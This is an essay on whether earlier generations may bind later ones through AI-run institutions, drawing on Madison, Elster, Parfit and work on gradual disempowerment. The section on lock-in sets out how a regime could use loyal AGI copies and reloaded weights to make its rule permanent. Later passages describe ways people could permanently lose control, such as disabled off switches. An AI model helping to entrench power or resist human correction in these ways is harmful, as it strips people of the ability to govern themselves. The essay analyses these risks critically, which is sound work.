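Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 4 February 1790, that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. They owe something for any improvements made by the dead that they enjoy. A debt taken on to repel an invasion may benefit people not yet born and take more than 19 years to repay. He considered such debts fair as long as later people do not owe more than earlier people advanced to them.

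Madison also feared disorder. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if those laws all expired on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what should replace them. And the obstacles that prevent a majority from repealing a bad law could also prevent it from renewing a good one. Something like this happened to an American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which expired in September 2004. Polls showed that most people wanted to keep the ban, and that March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it by ten years, but then defeated the bill that contained the extension.

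Madison saw no solution except to presume that people tacitly assent to existing laws unless they expressly dissent. Otherwise, he argued, even majority rule would not bind people who came of age after its adoption. His argument shows that societies need to presume that old laws continue, but it doesn't show that people who stay silent have agreed to them. Madison still hoped that Americans would use Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

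Hume had seen the problem with fixed dates forty years earlier. Someone dies and someone else is born every hour, so human generations don't replace each other all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. If they did, each generation could choose its own government. Under Jefferson's scheme, a woman who turned 21 the day after a vote would live under the result until she was 40.

Fixed rules can also give later people powers they would otherwise lack. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked how government by consent can rest on a constitution that forestalls later consent. Kis (2009) explains Holmes's answer in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*: a collection of individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that settling a procedure is different from ruling out a result.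 Voters can choose any rate of sickness benefit under a rule for counting votes, but not under a rule that the rate may never rise.

Successors can reasonably object to inherited rules that they cannot revise at a reasonable cost, but not to every rule they inherit. Madison's accounting helps to show what cost is reasonable. Suppose a supplier spends £20 million building a ministry's claims system and recovers it at £2 million a year. If a new government cancels after six years, the supplier can fairly ask it for the remaining £8 million. A cancellation fee of £40 million would be twice what the supplier spent, and its main effect would be to stop the government from cancelling.

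### Four kinds of entrenchment

Entrenchment is any feature of a rule or system, legal or technical, that makes it harder to reverse than it was to adopt. A constitution might do this openly by letting a simple majority put an AI system in charge of claims but requiring two-thirds to remove it. Huq's *The Function of Article V* reports that comparative studies have found a strong correlation between rigid constitutional texts and constitutional failure, even though founders may think that entrenchment makes their work last. Huq still defends the American amendment rule, which is among the hardest to satisfy.

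A government can bind its successors through a contract with an AI supplier, which attracts less attention than legislation. A ten-year agreement can outlast two governments, and a minister who wants to end it may find the case records in a format only the supplier can read. Parliament can change the law, but it may still have to compensate the supplier.

Technical design can entrench a rule even when the law and the contract allow changes. If the founders train a rule into the model instead of putting it in a file that officials can edit, a later minister who wants to change it has to get the model retrained. Some designers might want rules to be this hard to change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its future AI systems would not help it trample on other countries. It warns that such a guarantee would probably mean suppressing people's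 ability to modify the systems' goals, an ability many regard as a basic protection against accidents. The same technique could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

The human alternative to an AI system can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, as officials retire and the ministry doesn't replace them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, describes a threshold below which human capacity becomes very hard to restore, because rebuilding it has to compete with AI systems for resources. Suppose a minister wants officials back after ten years. She must pay for years of training, after which they will still get 12 claims in 100 wrong, while the system gets 4 wrong. Each year the ministry will have a better use for the money, even if everybody agrees that it should be able to manage without the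 system. The threshold is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured where it lies for a benefits office. But a new government can repeal a statute, buy out a contract or pay to retrain the system within a year or two, and it can't produce fifty experienced officials that quickly.

### Instructions from a dead principal

The American constitution is old and hard to amend, but living judges decide what it means. Huq describes a common view that Americans have escaped the control of past generations largely because courts have amended the constitution informally. An automated institution might not allow its rules to be changed informally in this way.

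Suppose a ministry's 2027 rules provide an allowance for anyone who looks after a disabled parent "in person" for 35 hours a week. By 2047, a daughter may do this from another city by supervising a machine in her father's house. If people still administered the allowance, an official would probably stretch "in person" to include her, and a tribunal might agree, so the rule would change without a vote. An automated system that applied its founders' instructions as written would refuse her and everyone else in her position.

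A more capable system would try to infer what the founders meant, and it might well pay her, but it would still be following their wishes. An intent-aligned system can learn that it has misunderstood its principal when she corrects it. If the minister who set it up died in 2040, she can't correct it or tell it that she has changed her mind. The better the system is at carrying out her wishes, the more tightly she binds her successors. Human subordinates were never so reliable. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the defendant.

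Unreliable subordinates can also defeat good laws. From 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade American states to deny citizens the vote because of race, yet Southern officials used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. A system that faithfully applied the amendment would have served those citizens far better. Whether obeying founders is good therefore depends on their instructions, which later people need to be able to judge for themselves.

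Waldron objects that a people who appoint judges to enforce its constitution gives up some control, because judges have to interpret vague principles. Kis explains this objection through the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens safely and ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Ulysses remained in control of himself because the crew followed exact orders. An AI system that followed exact instructions would be more like the crew than any court is, so it would seem to answer this objection. But Ulysses chose to bind himself, while founders who set up such a system in 2027 would be binding their successors. Those successors may also simply disagree with the founders rather than be giving in to temptation, which is another of Waldron's objections.

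The ministry could avoid much of this by making the system's principal the current minister, acting under current law, rather than the people who wrote its first instructions. Founders who want to bind their successors will have a reason not to set it up this way.

### Could AI preserve goals for centuries?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged for extremely long periods. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. The research organisation Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) recounts how a dominant power could use it to make a constitution permanent:

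1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, such as control over police and military robots, including the power to stop anyone building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

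Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the constitution means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which a regime keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. Either method would remove what has always weakened old regimes: their members die and the next generation has different ideas.

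A regime might not need all this at the start. Its leaders could secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that each step has a 90% chance of success. Ten steps would last 10,230 years, and the chance of completing them all would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If each step added only ten years, the leaders would have the same 35% chance of lasting a single century. The result therefore depends on whether each period of control makes a longer one possible, which is hard to know in advance. Even with doubling, the chance of survival falls towards zero over enough steps unless the odds at each step also improve.

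The technical steps are uncertain too. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a well-behaved system might still help to develop a successor that behaves differently, and that steering AI across many generations is presumably harder than steering one system. Running fresh copies of the original avoids this problem, but a model frozen in 2035 would know nothing about the world of 2085. If it keeps learning, its goals may drift, and if it has to check its successors, it must judge systems far more capable than itself on problems it has never met. Progress in reading a model's goals from its internal workings may help, and Forethought expects it to.

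Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its argument for the importance of this century, and calls its main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. But people would still have to live under that power in the meantime. A claimant in 2060 could reasonably complain about instructions from 2027, and a ministry could preserve those instructions in an ordinary archive, without AGI.

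### Lives in being and sunset clauses

English landowners once tried to keep estates in the family for ever by specifying who would inherit in each generation. The rule against perpetuities, which courts developed after the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682, limited how far ahead they could do this. A gift of property fails unless it is certain from the start that who gets it will be settled within 21 years of the death of someone already alive, known as a "life in being". A woman may leave a farm to her childless son for life and then to his first child to reach 21, because any child of his will reach 21 or die within 21 years of his death. If she writes "30" instead, the gift to the grandchild traditionally fails, because the son might die when his only child is two, leaving up to 28 years before the gift was settled.

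Many places have relaxed the rule against perpetuities. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and England replaced it with a fixed 125-year limit for most new trusts in 2009. Charities can last forever even where the rule applies, but courts can redirect their money when the original purpose becomes impossible. In the 1840s, for example, English judges gave schools the income from a fund for ransoming British captives in North Africa. An automated institution that could run indefinitely would need some outside body with a similar power.

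A life in being plus 21 years is far too long a limit for the ministry. If the youngest member of the parliament of 2027 was 25 and lived to 95, the system could run until 2118. The limit also depends on people dying. If future technology let people live indefinitely, as Forethought thinks possible, the 21 years would never begin.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions, perhaps every 20 years, and cites Jefferson. It also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. The paper cites Intelsat as a precedent, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after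 five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A sunset for the ministry's system, starting in 2027, might have these terms:

1. The system's authority ends after five years or 200,000 decisions, whichever comes first, unless parliament passes a new act. Silence does not renew it.
2. The ministry keeps 15 officials, who decide 15,000 of its 50,000 annual claims without seeing the system's answers.
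3. If parliament refuses to renew, existing payments continue, and the system runs for one more year while the ministry trains another 35 officials.
4. The supplier's contract ends with the system's authority, and the ministry keeps the records in a format that anyone can use.
5. A year before the vote, independent auditors publish error rates for each group of claimants, for both the system and the officials.
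6. Claimants' right to appeal never expires.

At its normal rate of 35,000 claims a year, the system would reach the five-year limit first. If the ministry gave it ten times as many claims, it would need parliament's approval again in about seven months. The extra year deals with Madison's fear of disorder, because nobody's payments would stop on the day the law lapsed. At £50,000 for each official, the reserve would cost £750,000 a year, or £15 a claim. If parliament refused to renew the law and error rates did not change, the ministry would make 2,800 more wrong decisions a year without the system.

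This sunset clause could easily become a formality. Suppose that in 2030 the ministry saves money by cutting the reserve to three officials and letting them see the system's answers. In 2032 the auditors report that nobody could take over within a year. Ten days before the deadline, the government attaches the renewal to the annual increase in benefits, so that voting against the system means voting against the increase. Parliament passes the bill in an afternoon, and does the same in 2037. Both renewals are lawful, even though no member could sensibly have voted against them.

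Real sunset clauses have a mixed record. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It then made most of them permanent and repeatedly renewed the others, although three lapsed in 2020.

Parliament could make the ministry's sunset harder to evade by requiring a vote on renewal in a separate bill. It could also make one region decide all its claims by hand for a month every two years. If the region failed, parliament could renew the system for only one year at a time until the ministry had rebuilt its staff. By the vote of 2047, some members of parliament will have lived with the system since childhood, and that month may be the only time they see claims decided by hand.

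## Preferences formed under AI-run institutions

When parliament votes in 2047 on a claims system installed in 2027, many voters will never have dealt with a human caseworker and may not want to. People who favour early automation can argue that today's adults dislike having software judge them because they grew up with human officials, managers and teachers, and that their grandchildren will grow up with AI in those jobs and be content with it. On this view, it hardly matters that nobody could ask the grandchildren first.

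Claimants may come to approve of AI casework, as predicted. But if 90% of them are satisfied in 2047, that could be because AI casework is better or because they have never known anything else, and a satisfaction survey would give the same result either way. A grown child's approval of her upbringing raises the same difficulty, but she can at least compare herself with people her age whose parents chose differently, while a whole generation may have nobody to compare itself with.

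### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox sees some grapes that he can't reach, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fox to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. He was criticising utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By their standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

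The argument from future contentment can be circular in the same way. Suppose the ministry lets its last official go in 2035. In 2060 a woman claiming sickness benefit says she wouldn't want to discuss her illness with an official. If she thinks so only because there are no officials, her opinion can't justify getting rid of them.

People also change what they want on purpose. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, but he had trouble distinguishing it from what the fox does. He suggested, among other things, that the fox's change is unconscious. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. He argues instead that adaptive preferences depend on "covert influence", meaning that their explanation must stay hidden from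 the person who holds them. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour once he admitted why he did so. A claimant who decides to stop wishing for a human official and to get good at dealing with the system can admit her reasons and still hold her new preference.

Learning is hard to tell apart from adaptation. Mongin (1991) discusses Elster's case of a farmer who works in the city and then returns nostalgically to the countryside. He may have learned that farming suits him better, or he may just be used to it. Both kinds of change can be irreversible, and they look alike to an observer.

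Giving up a wish that makes someone miserable can also be sensible. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans who recommended it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of children who wish they could fly and later give up the wish. Unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, they don't have to believe anything false. Breakey also separates adaptation from resignation, in which people still hate their situation but stop thinking that their wishes count.

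Three claimants in 2060 might therefore all say in a survey that they accept the system. The first would have liked to talk to a person but sees no point in dwelling on it. The second is the only one like the fox. She is sure that officials were lazy and rude, although she has never met one or read anything about them. The third hates the system but assumes nobody would listen.

Even the first claimant's attitude gives the ministry less justification than it might hope for. Nobody took the ability to fly away from children, but the ministry could hire officials again. Breakey argues that an adapted preference gives a person real reasons to accept or refuse what happens to her, but gives nobody a good reason to allocate opportunities to other people. So the claimant can agree to have the system decide her own claim, but the ministry can't cite her agreement as grounds for denying her daughter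 an official.

A preference formed under an AI-run institution still counts. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She grows up loving the game, and forbidding it now would harm her. Likewise, a ministry that abolished its AI system overnight in 2060 and brought back human officials might wrong people who had built their lives around that system.

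### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about poverty. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still report being happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies", as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him. Sen therefore refused to measure well-being by happiness alone. Nussbaum went further and drew up a list of things that every person should be able to do and be. She held that when injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit has deformed people's preferences, their not wanting something on the list doesn't settle whether they should have it.

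The evidence that deprived people adapt in this way is mixed. Tania Burchardt analysed the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of that year. She found that among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. That fits the theory, although a teenager whose family needs her wages may leave school without having lowered her ambitions. David Clark, writing about poorer countries, concluded that the available evidence gave the theory only limited support.

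Many people also find the theory insulting, because it seems to imply that a poor woman doesn't know her own mind and that richer people should decide for her. In a 2011 book, the philosopher Serene Khader tried to keep the idea without the insult. According to the review *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that form in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that people might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. On this definition, the fault lies in the conditions. People with such preferences may be choosing reasonably among poor options, and outsiders who want to help should work out with them what a better life would be. The reviewer objects that Khader draws a factual conclusion from a moral premise.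 Even if it is disrespectful to say that someone lacks autonomy, she may still lack it.

That objection seems right, but Khader's list of observers' mistakes is useful either way. One mistake is to treat a choice between bad options as a deep preference. If claimants can reach an official only after three hours on hold, their choice of the AI system shows little about which they would like better. Another is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. A driver may put up with constant monitoring, for example, because the job lets her live near her mother. A third is to confuse difference with deprivation. An observer who loved his own teachers may assume that a woman taught by AI has missed something essential, when she has had a good education of another kind.

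Khader's definition is also hard to meet. A person can flourish without ever meeting a caseworker, provided her money arrives and someone can correct mistakes. She can probably flourish without ever having a human manager too. A child who grew up without any adult who taught and confided in her is a much stronger case, because almost any list of what basic flourishing requires includes close relationships with people.

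### Forgetting what came before

People may misjudge an arrangement because they don't know what it replaced. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline only from there. The term also describes the general tendency of each generation to take the conditions of its youth as normal. Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* attributes this to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions.

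Some of the best evidence comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations fell steeply over about 60 years. Researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing grounds as the youngest did. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones had. Older fishers have had more chances of a record day, but that alone can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

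*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Brazil, 73% of the older beach-seine fishermen, who fish with nets from the shore, recognised that one shark species had been overfished. Beginners thought it was naturally rare there.

Knowledge can reduce the effect. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) compared hundreds of British people's beliefs about ten bird species with historical records. Younger people were generally worse at recognising changes, but knowing about nature and spending time in it helped to close the gap, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental management?* (2021) studied 44 professionals and volunteers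 who monitor birds in England or set targets for them. Their experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were, had been or should be, though the sample was small. The differences were also small, probably because these people knew the records and didn't have to rely on memory.

Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two kinds of forgetting in 2009. In generational amnesia, young people never knew the earlier state. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and think things were always as they are now. A woman born in 2040 would have generational amnesia if she didn't know that clerks used to phone claimants before stopping their payments. A man who got such a call in 2026 but insists in 2047 that the ministry only ever sent letters would have personal amnesia, and couldn't correct her mistake because he shares it. Researchers could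 detect personal amnesia by asking the same people in 2027 and 2047 what happens when someone misses a deadline, and comparing their answers with the ministry's files.

The comparison with fish is limited because biologists can count fish and almost everyone agrees that a collapse is bad, whereas people disagree about whether losing human caseworkers is bad. People who forget what the old office was like can also come to think it was better than it was, so an accurate record would include its queues as well as its phone calls. If officials took six weeks and got 12 claims in 100 wrong, a claimant in 2060 who has only seen kindly clerks in old films may want them back because of a false impression.

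### Telling adaptation from good judgment

Suppose most claimants in 2047 say they prefer the AI system. Their preference would be better evidence if they knew what a human office was like, and better still if they had tried one. The ministry could ask 1,000 people who had only ever dealt with the system to spend one year with experienced officials and another with the system, with half starting with the officials, and then choose between them.

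If 75% of each half chose whichever they had used last, habit would explain most of the result, as it might with the farmer. If 80% of both halves chose the AI system, that would be good evidence that it suited them better. If most of both halves chose the officials, they had earlier been content with the AI system largely because they didn't know the alternative. Two years may be too short to overcome habits formed over as many as twenty years, so even 80% support for the AI system in both halves would not be conclusive. The officials would also have to be good at the job, because inexperienced ones would make even a poor AI system look better by comparison.

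It also matters whether the system shaped the preference. A claims system might mention at the end of every decision that an official would have taken six weeks. A tutor might suggest for twelve years that human teachers lose their temper. Auditors could look for such messages, and researchers could compare people who had and hadn't received them. Researchers could also tell people where their preference may have come from and see whether they keep it. This test uses Colburn's idea that an adaptive preference depends on a hidden explanation. The philosopher Donald Bruckner similarly counts an adapted preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test that Breakey borrows. But a tutor that shaped a person's preferences may also have shaped how she reflects on them.

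Elster also suggested that if a person can imagine something better than her best available option, her wants have not simply shrunk to fit what is available. A claimant who prefers the system to officials but complains about its poor explanations is therefore more convincing than one who thinks nothing could improve it.

Such a trial is feasible for caseworkers as long as some human officials remain. A driver who has never had a human manager could try one for six months, if the firm still employed anyone who could do the job. But an adult who was taught by AI as a child can't repeat her schooling with human teachers. Researchers could only compare her with people who had human teachers, and those people would have grown up with different values.

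### Young people and AI so far

No adult has had only AI caseworkers, managers and teachers since childhood, so there is no direct evidence of how such people would judge them. Surveys of today's young people are a poor substitute, but they don't show young people simply becoming content with AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, about six in ten Americans under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. The question was about AI's effects on society, so the answers don't show whether young people would accept an AI system's decision about their own benefits.

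Familiarity may even make people warier of AI. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. But this finding is about knowledge of AI and willingness to use it, so it may not predict whether people who have lived under AI decisions will accept being refused something by an AI.

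Age differences are also hard to interpret. If 25-year-olds accepted automated refusals more readily than 65-year-olds, the younger group might have grown used to software, or might have had fewer claims refused. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people into middle age and account for any improvement in the systems over that time.

### The same doubt about human rule

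The reasons to doubt the preferences of the claimant of 2060 also apply to people now. They grew up with human officials, and most have never had a capable AI system handle a claim from start to finish. Their attachment to human judgment may be partly habit, and it would fail the test that requires people to have tried both.

Earlier generations would also have rejected institutions that most people now rightly value. A villager used to taking his troubles to a lord who knew his family might have been appalled to have a stranger in an office settle them by written rules. In 1908 opponents of votes for women, many of them women, founded a league in London that later gathered more than 300,000 signatures. If their approval had been necessary, British women might have waited much longer for the vote.

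Elster's example was the Industrial Revolution. As Mongin sets it out, people before it preferred their own society to the coming industrial one, and people after it preferred the industrial one. But the later generation could also conceive of a fairer industrial society, which made them think less of the one they had. Elster counted the change as a gain in autonomy, partly because people now wanted more than they could get. Mongin points out that the change fails another of Elster's tests, which rules out a reversal of this kind. He also finds it puzzling to assume that people before the Industrial Revolution could rank a society they had never seen.

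The same puzzle affects anyone in 2026 who claims to know that life under AI-run institutions would be worse, or that people would be right to like it. The case for women's suffrage rested on reasons that people could examine at the time, such as women's equal stake in the laws, and not on a forecast that women would come to like voting. Women who got the vote could decline to use it or campaign to have it removed, so their later support for it meant more than the contentment of a claimant who can no longer ask for a human official.

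## Future people's missing consent and gradual disempowerment

Suppose a woman born in 2040 claims sickness benefit in 2060. Nobody could have asked her in 2027 whether she wanted an AI system to decide her claim. If missing consent were a wrong in itself, every generation would wrong the next, because each one settles the language, borders, debts and constitution of people who don't exist yet. Her complaint has to be about what earlier people did rather than their failure to ask her.

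Some philosophers doubt that the claimant can have any complaint against people who acted before her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the will theory of rights, on which a person has a right only if she can exercise it against someone, and the claimant has no power over a minister who died in 2045. The rival interest theory holds that a right protects a person's interests whether or not she can enforce it. The interest theory is more plausible, since babies have rights they can't enforce. It also answers the objection that people who don't exist have no rights. The claimant will have rights in 2060, and a decision in 2027 can damage the interests they protect, much as a careless builder can endanger a tenant who moves in thirty years later.

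If parliament sets a low rate of sickness benefit in 2027, a woman born later can campaign to raise it in 2060. But if parliament also gets rid of everyone who could check or replace the AI system, she may be unable to change the rate or anything else. Rawls thought that each generation owes its successors the conditions they need to establish and preserve just institutions, and that justice doesn't require it to save more once those institutions are secure. By that standard, people in 2027 must leave her able to govern herself, but they don't have to make her rich.

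### People who would not otherwise exist

Even this complaint faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. A choice that determines who will exist seems to make none of those people worse off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, if your parents had conceived a child a moment later, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg, and you would not exist. Large policies change when millions of couples conceive. The European Commission has estimated that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.

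In one of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the people who live worse would probably never have been born if the community had conserved its resources, because its members would have had children at different times, often with different partners.

Delegation to AI could have the same structure. Suppose that in 2027 a country chooses between a fast handover, which puts AI systems in charge of most work and government within ten years, and a slow one, which keeps people able to do those jobs. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so by 2150 hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. Under the fast handover, a woman called Mira is born in 2120. She is healthy and comfortable, but neither she nor anyone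 else can influence the laws she lives under. The country of 2027 could defend itself like this:

1. A choice wrongs someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If the country had chosen the slow handover, Mira would never have existed.
3. Her life is worth living.
4. So the fast handover did not make her worse off.
5. So it did not wrong her.

A few philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept conclusions of this kind. Many others reject premise 1. James Woodward discusses a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the agent saved Smith's life but still wronged him. Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child owes its existence to the contract and has a life worth living, but the couple's act is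 still outrageous. Other philosophers say that a choice can harm someone by leaving her worse off than she ought to be, even if she would not otherwise have existed. On that view, if Mira ought to have some say over the laws that bind her, the fast handover harms her.

Parfit objected that someone who is glad to exist might be said to waive such a right, as an unconscious patient would waive her right not to be cut open. But the surgeon has to cut the patient to save her, whereas nobody has to keep Mira powerless to keep her alive, so she can be glad she was born and still want a vote.

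Another answer is that people can owe duties to whoever will fit a description. A retiring minister should leave the files in order for her successor, even if she has no idea who that will be. Likewise, the country may owe "the citizens of 2150" a working democracy, even though its choice helps determine who they are. Parfit doubted that a duty to a description could explain why it is wrong to treat a particular person in a certain way. His objection is serious when applied to a child's health, but less so for political powers, which already belong to whoever holds an office or a vote.

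Parfit thought that the correct moral theory would not depend on harm to particular people. The simplest theory of that kind ranks outcomes by everyone's total wellbeing. Under that theory, the fast handover would be better if it produced more wellbeing, and Mira's lack of power would have no separate weight.

The problem doesn't arise for children who are already alive. A girl who is six in 2027 exists under either policy, and she will be 39 in 2060. If the fast handover has made her vote useless by then, it has made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The philosopher David Heyd makes a similar point about someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if the glass can't make that child worse off, it can injure the neighbour's child. Claims like the six-year-old's don't cover harms that begin after everyone now alive has died, but many forecasts of gradual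 disempowerment fall within her lifetime.

Non-identity also makes it harder to say whom a policy affects. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measured a person's stake in a decision by comparing how her interests fare under each option, but Mira has no interests under the slow handover because she wouldn't exist. On a strict reading, she therefore has no stake in the policy that left her without influence. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle covers everyone a decision could possibly affect, which seems to include people who might have existed but never will.

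The all-subjected principle avoids this difficulty because it involves no such comparison. The system binds Mira in 2150, however she came to be born. Since it binds her only then, she can claim a vote in 2150 that can still change something, but not a vote in 2027.

### Consent to each step

A series of free choices could leave her without one. As an illustration, suppose that five cohorts in turn each hand over to AI 20% of the decisions that people still make. The share that people keep is

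0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

so two-thirds of the decisions have gone, although no cohort approved a loss of two-thirds. The fifth cohort gave up only 8 of the original 100 decisions, because people were making just 41 by then. If each cohort takes the conditions of its own youth as normal, it may not notice the total.

These figures are invented, and nobody could count real decisions this way because some matter more than others. Setting a national budget matters more than choosing a typeface. The total depends on whether people take any decisions back. If each cohort handed over its 20% and then took back a tenth of all the decisions AI then made, people would still make 48% of decisions after five cohorts. If later cohorts did the same, the share would eventually settle at about 36% instead of falling towards zero.

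The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls a related pattern the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation pursues modest benefits for itself and the combined effect is severe harm to later generations. The cohorts in the illustration needn't be selfish. The third might correctly judge that its handover, from 64% to 51%, was worthwhile, but its consent covers only that step and its own members. If the fifth cohort can take decisions back, a defender could fairly reply that nobody ever approved the whole history of the English language either.

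### How the loss could become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people who survive as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Dependence and temporary delegation alone do not meet this definition. A country that needed ten years to train new officials would have a serious problem, but it would not be permanently disempowered.

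This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its principal. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that people who cede more control to AI will outcompete those who cede less. Suppose one haulage firm lets its AI system bid for contracts, while a rival has a manager approve each bid. If approval takes an hour and customers choose within a minute, the rival loses the business, even though both systems did what their owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, so human ability may decline before AI can do the whole job.

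Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, but their share of economic influence keeps shrinking, and economic growth can hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another classification, by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. The systems could disenfranchise people while still following orders.

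Suppose, then, that every AI system shuts down whenever its principal asks. People could still lose their influence for good in several ways:

- A government that no longer needs soldiers or workers might become a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.
- A company's board might disable its own off switch for fear that hackers, or some of its own members, would misuse it.
- Legislators who came to believe that AI systems have moral rights might forbid anyone to shut them down, and then make that law impossible to repeal.
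- The switch might still work, but nobody would dare to use it, because the hospitals and power stations would stop too.

Some of these outcomes would be harder to reverse than others. A country could rebuild its hospitals' manual systems over several expensive years, but people living under the dictatorship might have no comparable option. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a simulation in which human institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of when a real country would reach that point.

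### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

If AI systems do what people want, the people they work for could ask them where delegation is leading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful, superintelligent assistants would warn them if they were about to lose power. They could probably agree to stop, since there are so few of them and AI could help them negotiate. People would also still own capital and could tax any income AI systems earned. The essay's guess is that if alignment succeeds technically, a future in which every human loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

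This is a good reason to doubt that presidents and chief executives would lose power along with everyone else. But the essay accepts that economic and political competition could take power away from most people while a small elite keeps it, and the driver at the logistics firm would not belong to that elite.

Whether a warning helps also depends on who bears the cost. Suppose that ten haulage firms are each deciding whether to dismiss their last human planners, which would be worth 5 points to each firm. In one version, each firm's dismissals also cost all ten firms 1 point each, because everyone will have fewer planners to call on in an emergency. Each firm gains 4 points by going ahead, whatever the others do, but if all ten go ahead, each ends up with

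5 − 10 = −5.

An honest AI adviser would point this out, and the firms would have a good reason to agree to keep their planners.

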